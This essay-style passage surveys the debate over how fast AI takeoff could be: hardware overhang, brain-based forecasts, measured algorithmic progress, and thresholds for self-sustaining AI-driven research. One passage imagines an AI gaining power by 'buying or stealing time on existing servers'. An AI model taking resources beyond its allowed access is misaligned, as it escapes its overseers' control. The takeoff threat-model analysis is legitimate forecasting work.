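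The day after their talk, Sandberg (2010) explained in *Why early singularities are softer* that they doubted the step from hardware to software. He found continued progress in hardware plausible, but argued that cheap hardware does not give people the knowledge to write the program. Faster computers had brought remarkable improvements in chess, text processing and computer vision, but in many other fields the link between hardware and performance was weak, and better software often produced bigger jumps. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but the intelligence of programs had not grown on anything like that scale.

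Sandberg suspected that AI research must largely be done in sequence. Important insights are rare, and researchers need the results of one experiment before they can plan the next. He thought 10,000 people working on a problem for one year probably could not beat 1,000 people working on it for ten, even though the total hours are the same. If he was right, software progress would be slow and intermittent however fast computers became.

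The speed of the transition then depends on which obstacle is overcome last. If it is hardware, somebody will run the first human-level AI as soon as a well-funded project can afford a powerful enough machine. Sandberg imagined a future counterpart of the Sequoia supercomputer or Google's servers. The AI will need most of that machine, so there will be little room for more copies. It can grow only as people build more hardware, so at first the intelligence explosion will go at about the pace of Moore's Law.

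If software is the last obstacle, computers pass the human-equivalent level and keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time someone finds them, there is surplus computing power, which Sandberg called a "hardware overhang", and it makes a sudden intelligence explosion possible. Optimists about software should therefore expect an early, gradual transition, and pessimists a late, sudden one. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late, smooth transition.

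At the 1992 workshop Vinge described, a minority suspected that the brain was vastly more powerful than most of the others believed. If they were right, hardware could still be the last obstacle in the second half of this century, and the transition would be late and gradual. Hanson's account of small insights leads to the same result in another way. If each insight lets programs do a few more jobs, businesses will buy computers to run those programs. By the time a program reaches the human level, less capable ones will already occupy much of the world's hardware, and its owners will have to outbid the businesses running them.

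Shulman and Sandberg also assumed that an AI's effective intelligence is proportional to its hardware. Critics of rapid takeoff have pointed to chess, where each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of rating points. If intelligence in general works this way, a thousandfold hardware surplus, which is about ten doublings, would add only ten equal steps. Some Go programs of the 1990s gained nothing from faster machines because they relied on hand-written knowledge. More speed began to help only after programmers found a new search method.

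Running many copies of the AI avoids that problem but faces the one Sandberg had described. If 10,000 people cannot do ten years of research in one year, neither can 10,000 copies of an AI that thinks at human speed. Copies that think faster would still have to wait for experiments. The bottleneck that delays AI may therefore also slow the research AI does afterward.

### Whether earlier would be safer

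Sandberg concluded from this argument that most societies would be unprepared for a sudden breakthrough after years of disappointing results. There would be little time to make the AIs docile, the first project to succeed would have a large advantage, and competitors would be tempted to neglect safety. He suggested that if AI seemed to be making little progress, people might need institutions to limit arms races, or might even need to slow Moore's Law deliberately. But he saw little incentive to maintain such protections against an event that looked unlikely, and asked who would want to slow Moore's Law.

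The alternative was to bring the transition forward. Researchers could try to remove the software obstacles now, though Sandberg assumed somebody would already have done so if it were easy. They could also work on brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in detail and simulating it. An emulation would need less understanding of intelligence but a great deal of hardware, so it might arrive while hardware was still scarce. If neuroscience turned out to be the slow part, though, emulations would have an overhang too.

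Yudkowsky had also wanted AI early, for different reasons. In the *Plan* he wanted to finish it before a war fought with nanotechnology, and in 2001 he feared that cheap computing would let careless projects catch up. Neither reason depends on an early takeoff being slow, and he expected a fast one. Shulman and Sandberg's argument still supports his preference for 2005 over 2010. If 10¹³ operations a second was enough for a seed AI, as he told Hanson in 1998, the trend in his 1996 letter would have given the largest computers about six times the necessary power in late 2005 and about 65 times in late 2010.

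A softer takeoff may not be safer, because building AI early gives people more time to react to it but less time to prepare. Waiting might be worth a faster takeoff if ten more years of research would show how to give an AI good goals, but otherwise it only makes the hardware surplus larger. Sandberg acknowledged that emulation would not solve the problem of friendliness, but he thought it had an advantage over AI in this respect and would at least give people more time to work on the problem.

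### The argument between 2011 and 2014

The overhang soon became a standard part of the Singularity Institute's case for a fast takeoff. Salamon (2011), who worked there, gave four reasons why AI might advance rapidly after it reached human level. The first was that software can complete serial steps much faster than a brain can. She wrote that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck. If so, by the time somebody had designed the program, the available hardware might run it at far more than human speed. Her second reason was that people can copy software.

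In a 2012 book chapter, Luke Muehlhauser and Salamon called the surplus a "computing overhang". They imagined Moore's Law continuing while the algorithms for general intelligence proved extremely difficult. Once somebody had the algorithms, AIs could spread across the existing hardware and soon outnumber people. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* cites their chapter for the term.

Some advocates of an intelligence explosion thought a shortage of hardware would hardly matter. Sandberg had asked which of several bottlenecks would most limit an AI's growth, including the hardware it needed compared with the hardware available. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* replied that these bottlenecks were unlikely to be significant. Someone who holds that view can expect a fast takeoff without a hardware overhang.

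Yudkowsky's 1998 model left out how long each round of self-improvement takes. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) illustrates why this matters with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. Growth was this slow only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had multiplied by 1.0006, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

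An AI also has quick ways of using its gains, such as rewriting its code or buying or stealing time on existing servers, and slow ways, such as waiting for someone to build a chip factory. If each gain in ability leads to a further gain of 0.9 through better software and 0.2 through newly manufactured chips, the total of 1.1 is enough to sustain growth. Software alone is not enough, so the AI grows only as fast as factories can supply chips. If idle servers can provide the extra 0.2 at once, the AI grows at the speed of its software until it has used them up. A hardware overhang can therefore turn a slow takeoff into a fast one without any change in the program.

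Yudkowsky also described a case in which an AI soon gains little from reinvesting its improvements. If improvement is only the logarithm of the work put in, a million units of work yield about 14 units of improvement. When the AI adds those 14 to its million, the next round still yields about 14. Millions of AIs as able as the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one. Faster chips would also achieve little, so Intel would have no reason to build new factories. In 1999 he had worried that demand for chips would fail because ordinary software didn't need them, but in this case it would fail because even AI would benefit little from them.

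Yudkowsky placed a gradual speeding up of the whole economy between the extremes. He attributed this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. Yudkowsky favoured the explosion. He argued that human ancestors had gained a great deal of intelligence without each advance taking longer to evolve than the last, though he admitted in a note that this brief version of the argument was "incredibly oversimplified". Evolution's success at improving brains is in any case indirect evidence about how well an AI could improve itself. He proposed that each side write down its assumed returns as a curve, so that people could test the curves against history.

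Bostrom gave the overhang its widest audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined the speed of takeoff as the effort put into improving an AI divided by the AI's "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. A hardware overhang lowers recalcitrance because an AI that can move onto existing machines gains ability with little effort. In 1998 Bostrom had argued that the software would be ready at about the same time as the hardware, which would leave little surplus hardware. By 2014 he took seriously the possibility that the software would come much later.

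Bostrom kept Yudkowsky's term "seed AI", but the early documents had little visible influence on the development of the argument. Sandberg did not mention them in his 2010 summary. The opening survey of Yudkowsky's 2013 paper discussed Good, Hanson, Sandberg and the philosopher David Chalmers but not his own "Singularity Analysis", which had treated power and efficiency separately fifteen years earlier. Chalmers did credit "Staring into the Singularity" in 2010 for its concise version of the argument that computers would design ever faster computers. Yudkowsky had told Hanson in 1998 that this scenario was not plausible.

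### Yudkowsky's 2021 case against brain-based dates

Yudkowsky returned to Moravec in a 2021 essay on biology-inspired forecasts of AI. It is a dialogue, mostly between Yudkowsky and imaginary opponents, and it begins in 1988 with Moravec predicting human-level AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky accepts the hardware part of the prediction, since in 2008 supercomputers reached the speed Moravec had specified.

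Yudkowsky objects that the date of AI's arrival depends on three quantities: how much computing power is available each year, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had measured only the first. As knowledge grows, less computing power is needed, and AI becomes possible once the amount needed is no more than the amount available. Yudkowsky had used a similar picture in *Creating Friendly AI*. Neither version gives a date, because nobody can plot how the amount needed falls over time.

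He uses a joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", to show how an invented number can produce a precise date. Under this law, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth falls by one point every 18 months. If that minimum is now 200 and the cleverest people have an IQ of 190, they will be able to destroy the Earth in 15 years. Even if the law were true, the forecast would be worthless, because somebody made up the 200. He thinks Moravec's forecast depends in the same way on a made-up figure for the brain's operations per second.

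Moravec had not made up his figure for the brain, so Yudkowsky needed another argument for treating it as irrelevant. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People can see that brains and computers use energy differently. He argues that they also use computation differently, and that forecasters overlook this only because they don't know how a brain uses it or how a future AI would.

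The comparison with watts goes too far. Supplying 20 watts was never difficult, but a lack of computing power did prevent researchers from running some programs, as Moravec had shown for vision. A rough estimate of the brain's computing power may still help people predict when machines will stop being hopelessly weak, though not when somebody will write the program.

In 2021 Yudkowsky remained certain of one comparison with biology, that a skilled enough designer could build a human-level mind that performed fewer operations than a brain. He repeated the argument about slow neurons that he had given Fehlinger in January 2001. At that time he had used it to help support a date of 2008, but now he did not derive a number or a date from it.

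He also imagined a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a 1995 home computer, and said he used this, rather than the brain, to think about how far progress could go. This thought experiment is the strongest form of the idea that the right program could run on existing machines, but he does not say how long people would take to write such a textbook.

Yudkowsky's main target was a 2020 report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The report estimated how large a neural network would have to be to match a brain, how many training examples it would need and how much computing the training would take. It assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing required every two to three years, and reached a median date of 2050. Yudkowsky objected that people would find different methods instead of more efficient versions of the same one. Moravec could not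 have allowed for the enormous amount of computing needed for training, because in 1988 nobody knew how to train networks more than a few layers deep.

He recalled that even in 2007, the leading entry in a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings combined 107 small models. Its programmers had no standard way to turn much more computing power into one much better model. This example also limits the overhang argument, since spare hardware gives a sudden advantage only to a program that can use it.

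Muehlhauser, who read a draft, thought Yudkowsky should acknowledge his own early forecasts. Yudkowsky did so reluctantly, because he disliked people who treat their youthful mistakes as proof that nobody else can do better. He quoted his 1999 estimate that 2020 was the most realistic date for a seed AI, with a nanotechnological war before 2015, and remembered spray-painting "Singularity 2005" on a T-shirt. He also recalled reading Moravec's *Mind Children* at twelve, so the book was probably one source of his 1996 argument, although his figure for the brain came from elsewhere.

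He called his younger self wrong but "not completely foolish". He wrote that, for all anyone knew in 1999, a determined effort might have produced AI by 2005, and that the correct answer to when it would arrive was "I don't know." That is a fair judgement of the evidence at the time, but in January 2001 he was telling people that he knew how to build the AI and that 2025 seemed ridiculously late.

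### Replies to the essay

Readers objected first to the date of 2010. Moravec had said that a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain by then, not that anyone would use it for AI. One reader found a passage in *Mind Children* that put human equivalence 40 years away, in 2028. Another thought the book implied a range from 2010 to 2030. If they are right, Yudkowsky's leading example of a failed forecast was not yet due. His claim that such forecasts have never worked depends on this example, though his argument about the three quantities does not.

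A related reply was that Moravec did not need programs to appear as soon as the hardware did. He could argue that serious research would begin only once researchers had cheap computers, and would then take some years to succeed. The date would still follow the hardware trend, with a delay. A large overhang is less likely on this account, because researchers are using the new computers to look for the program as the machines arrive.

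Other readers asked what Yudkowsky would use instead. One argued that nobody can say a method "never works" without comparing its record with an alternative's, and judged Moravec's 1988 forecasts more reasonable than those Yudkowsky made ten years later. Yudkowsky's alternative was to expect no more than about two years' warning, and perhaps less. This is advice about preparation, and it does not help someone choose between a five-year project and a thirty-year one.

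In the dialogue, Yudkowsky has Open Philanthropy raise a good objection. He had said that 2050 was probably too late and also that the calculation behind it gave almost no information about when AI would come. Open Philanthropy asks how he can know in which direction the calculation is wrong if it is uninformative. He concedes that there is "some justice to that" and separates the two claims, saying that the calculation gives little information and that his belief that AI will come sooner rests on his own view of the field.

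Shulman defended the importance of hardware, arguing that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and human effort on software by only a few. He concluded that forecasters should give most attention to the input that had changed most. Sandberg had used much the same contrast in his 2010 summary to suggest that software was the obstacle, because so much extra hardware had achieved so little. Another reader replied to Shulman that a constant number of researchers still produces a growing stock of algorithms, so slow growth in their number does not mean that their discoveries contributed little.

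One reader in the discussion also used chess as a test, comparing Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship, with a later program. With the later program's better algorithms, someone could have won in 1995 with about a fiftieth of the winner's spending on computing. With modern hardware, they could have won with less than a thousandth, which makes hardware look much more important. But the reader noted that the result reverses if the goal is to match the best programs of 2015, because the old algorithms could hardly reach that level on any amount of hardware.

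## What modern AI shows about computing power and algorithms

Language models now provide much more evidence than chess does about what computing power and better methods each contribute to AI. A language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that learns by predicting text. People write the learning procedure, but training sets the numbers by running that procedure on thousands of chips for weeks or months. Developers therefore rely heavily on computing power to create the program, and Moravec's estimate for the brain did not include this computation.

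### Running a mind and finding one

Moravec estimated that a machine would need to perform 10¹⁴ operations a second to do a brain's work in real time. At that rate, a brain performs about 10²³ operations in its first 30 years (about 10⁹ seconds). OpenAI has not published how much computing it used to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, but outside estimates are about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or roughly 200 times the brain's total.

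| Estimate for the brain | Operations in 30 years | GPT-4's training by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ a second (Moravec, 1988) | 10²² | 2,000 times more |
| 10¹⁴ a second (Moravec, 1998) | 10²³ | 200 times more |
| 10¹⁷ a second (Yudkowsky, 1996) | 10²⁶ | One-fifth as much |

The result depends heavily on the estimate for the brain. By Yudkowsky's 1996 estimate, GPT-4's training took only as many operations as a child's brain performs in six years. The two totals also cover different work, because a child starts with a brain shaped by evolution, while a network's training usually starts from random numbers.

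This evidence counts against Moravec's use of hardware progress to predict when human-level AI would arrive, because computers that could run a human-level program were not necessarily powerful enough to train one. It does not refute his estimate of the computing power needed to run a mind.

Training also changes the argument about hardware overhang. If a run of GPT-4's size takes 100 days, the machines perform about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. That is enough to run 23,000 minds at Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second each, or 23 at Yudkowsky's 10¹⁷. Shulman and Sandberg's gradual case assumed that the first human-level AI would need most of the machine it ran on. A developer who trained such an AI would already own the larger machine used for training, and could run many copies at once if the AI was about as efficient as a brain.

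Moravec doubted that anyone would pay for a supercomputer to imitate one person, but developers can train a model once and sell its work to millions of people, so they have spent far more than he expected. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite growth in training computing of four to five times a year since 2010. Moravec's trend, a doubling every 18 months, is growth of only 1.6 times a year. Over 13 years, it would multiply computing by about 400, while growth of 4.5 times a year would multiply it by about 300 million. On a logarithmic scale, Moravec's trend accounts for only about 30 per cent of the growth. Most of the difference must come from larger budgets, specialised chips and longer runs.

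### How quickly methods improve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing it takes each year to train a model to a fixed level of ability. If the rate is threefold a year, a level of ability that takes 900 chips a month to reach this year would take 300 chips a month next year and 100 the year after. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) put the rate at about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023.

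Individual tests are poorly suited to tracking such a trend because models soon score close to 100 per cent on them. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. They then used three families of Llama models to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing. Models within a family share their methods and data but differ in the computing used to train them, so comparing them shows the effect of computing alone.

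In their equation, a model's ability is C = k log F + b, where F is the computing used in training, k is the benefit of extra computing and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k at 0.168 and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The computing needed to reach a given ability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

This estimate ranges from 1 to 50, largely because of k. The Llama 2 family gives a rate of four times a year, and Llama 3.1 gives 20 times a year. If extra computing seems to help less, more of the same progress has to come from better methods.

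MIRI, which began as the Singularity Institute, has produced one of the highest estimates of algorithmic progress. Its Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked how quickly the smallest amount of computing that had reached each of a series of ability levels fell between 2023 and 2025. The median reduction was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

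These figures describe how little computing power a developer needs to match an ability that an existing model already has. Matching can be easier than leading, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one. An AI trying to surpass every existing model on fixed hardware has no better model to copy, so the high estimates are weak evidence of how fast such an AI could improve.

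In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader objected that the rates varied too much between levels for the method to be reliable. The rate at one level was about 30,000 times a year. The reader also suspected that the result depended heavily on two models that had used unusually large amounts of computing for their ability. Removing both lowered the average from about 60 to 44 but left the median at 16, which answers the objection about the two models better than the one about variation between levels.

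| Source | What it measures | Central estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Main phase of training, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64, with later data |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models on a combined scale | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with an earlier model | 20 times, as an overall judgement | 2 to 200 |

Anson Ho, who led the first two studies, reviewed this evidence in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His own guess was ten times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that it was between 2 and 50. He warned that developers may train models to do well on tests without making them equally good at other work, which would make progress look faster than it is.

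If training computing grows 4.5 times a year and methods improve threefold a year, the combined effect equals that of 13.5 times as much computing with unchanged methods. Better methods then contribute 42 per cent of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If methods instead improve sixfold a year, they contribute 54 per cent, and if tenfold, 60 per cent. On these figures, Moravec's emphasis on computing and Yudkowsky's on design each account for at most about half of the growth.

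### Improvements that need large machines

Dividing the credit this way assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computing on a small machine as on a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, using small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They replaced modern components with older ones and measured how much more computing the network needed to reach the same accuracy.

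Most components made less than a twofold difference. With all the changes they tested, a modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network researchers commonly used for language before Transformers. Multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7 times, so some improvements overlapped. The total stayed below 100 times even when they included published estimates for changes they could not test. By contrast, the rate in the 2024 study implied a gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023.

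Gundlach and colleagues found a likely explanation when they trained larger networks. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 times at modest accuracy to 29 times at higher accuracy. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gave an advantage of 352 times. A better rule for dividing computing between a larger network and more training text added a factor of 3.7, again mainly at large scale, and the remaining changes added a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a gain of about 3,400 times. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of the gain when it is measured in logarithms.

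On a budget of 10¹⁶ operations, by contrast, the total gain might be only about 20-fold. Hardware that doubles in speed every two years becomes 32 times faster in a decade.

The large figures are extrapolated from experiments on networks with fewer than 30 million adjustable numbers, and the computing budgets of 2023 were roughly 100,000 times larger than those of the LSTM runs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had tested for this kind of dependence on scale and reported that it was negligible. That study compared published models that differed in many ways. Gundlach and colleagues could change one thing at a time, but only on a small scale.

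If their extrapolation is right, it supports part of what each side in the dispute believed. Yudkowsky told Hanson in 1998 that AI advances through a few big wins, and the move to the Transformer alone accounts for 72 per cent of the reconstructed gain. But most of that gain appeared only because developers kept using larger machines, as Moravec would have expected. A researcher who invented the Transformer on the computers of 1998 would have seen a modest improvement and might have discarded it.

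Hanson and Lenat also have a case, because the experiments did not test better training data, which Ho thought probably explained much of the progress, according to the Epoch AI essay. Developers spend billions of dollars a year on filtering text, producing artificial examples and building practice tasks. This work resembles Hanson's many small insights more than a single discovery. It also partly supports Lenat's view that a program needs a great deal of knowledge, although modern models learn theirs from text instead of from entries that people write by hand.

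The dependence of algorithmic progress on scale weakens the case for a takeoff on fixed hardware. Much of the measured progress may have come from using old discoveries on larger machines, and such gains end when the machines stop growing. An AI with a fixed number of chips would have to keep making new discoveries, and might not recognise the best ones without a large experiment. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which the computing power used in training sets a limit on ability, and better algorithms can only raise ability to that limit.

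They also give a reason for doubt, which is that researchers may have found methods that suit large machines because they expected to have larger ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, people or AI systems would have more reason to look for methods that work well on the chips they had. Scale-dependence is also a stronger objection to takeoff on a desktop computer than to takeoff in an existing data centre, where a new method that works best at large scale could deliver a large gain at once.

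### AI research without more chips

Researchers now ask whether AI could speed up AI research enough to keep progress accelerating on the same chips. This is close to Yudkowsky's 1998 case in which computing power stays fixed and efficiency rises. Cunningham and colleagues think the phrase "recursive self-improvement" plausibly originated with him.

However, they study a different process from his, and nobody has built a hand-designed seed AI. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) still described self-improvement as a program replacing most of its own source code from one generation to the next. Current AI systems mainly help people write code and run experiments for the next model, which then gets its abilities from a new training run. Each round needs a large machine and takes time. A seed AI might need neither, or might not work at all,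 and measurements of language models cannot settle which.

The modern process depends heavily on the returns to research, r. Doubling the total research ever done on AI software multiplies the software's efficiency by 2^r. If AI systems do all the research and their number rises in proportion to efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but there are twice as many researchers to do it.

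| Returns r | Successive doubling times, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 2, 4, 8 years |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 years |
| 2 | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 years |

At r = 2, the doubling times never add up to more than about 3.4 years, however many doublings there are. The doubling times in Yudkowsky's recursive Moore's Law of 1996 also have a finite sum, but he assumed that each doubling took no more research than the last. This corresponds to an infinite r, the most favourable assumption possible.

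Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, according to the Epoch AI essay. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's report on the subject, pointed out that these estimates assume methods improve only threefold a year. Faster progress from the same amount of research would mean higher returns and a stronger case for acceleration through software alone. Ho accepted this correction but added that the estimates would be too high if much of the progress came from larger training runs rather than from researchers' work. On balance he thought a software explosion less likely than before, though he still saw about a 15 per cent chance that methods would improve 100,000-fold in a year once AI had automated the research.

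### Whether researchers can replace experiments

More AI researchers may achieve little if they all have to wait for the same chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for evidence in the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company responds to that change by using far more computing per researcher, computing and researchers are good substitutes.

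Their first model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning that companies use about 2.58 per cent more computing per researcher when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing. Any value above 1 suggests that extra research labour could make up for a shortage of chips, perhaps through better-chosen experiments.

The second model counted experiments close in size to the largest current AI models. Computing was getting cheaper, but AI models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive. The same data gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If this model is right, extra researchers are almost useless without more large experiments, and self-improvement on fixed hardware soon stalls.

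The study has only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that computing for research was always one-third of computing for training. They acknowledge that if the proportion changed much over time, both results could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong. The results are more useful for showing what researchers need to measure than for deciding which answer is right.

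### How close the feedback is to sustaining itself

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of whether AI was now contributing enough to research for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiplied together the returns to research, the effect of better methods on AI ability, and the effect of AI ability on research. Progress keeps accelerating on its own if the product is greater than 1.

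They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of the scale that Ho and colleagues devised. They assumed that research effort and the efficiency of methods both triple each year, and so set the returns to research at 1. They put the second quantity at 6.5, so each additional index point has to raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

To estimate the actual effect, they used a survey in which engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Leading Claude models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. They thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high. In a survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, people reported becoming 1.4 to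 2 times as productive. A twofold gain over 16 points would be about 4 per cent a point.

The threshold is sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. With Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate in the same formula, it falls to about 9 per cent, almost exactly the engineers' figure. With a tenfold rate, it falls to about 7 per cent, below the engineers' figure. But if research effort also grew fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold would be about 11 per cent. The conclusion that AI has not reached self-sustaining acceleration therefore depends on uncertain inputs, although METR's lower figure supports it in all these cases.

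An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise in the gain per point. If the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again, the recent gain would be 19 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be rising. They note that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Both figures show that developers use AI much more, but lines of code and computing are poor measures of how much research gets done.

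Research can also speed up in one respect and stall in another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) distinguishes between AI progress that yields more research per unit of computing and progress that lets AI do tasks only people could do before. If tasks that still require people take up a tenth of a project's time and have to happen in sequence with the rest, the project finishes only ten times faster even if AI does everything else instantly. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in 1998 between an AI that merely optimised its existing code and one that could add new abilities. The 2026 model leaves out shortages of computing for training and experiments, so it cannot show whether AI could overcome them.

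METR has tested something closer to self-improvement by asking AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors' work cost roughly $2,500 per 1 per cent of improvement. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Hanson had predicted this pattern in 1998. Yudkowsky replied that a more intelligent AI would write a new list of ideas. To test this, researchers would need to run successive generations of models on the same task and measure whether each gets substantially further before it stops.
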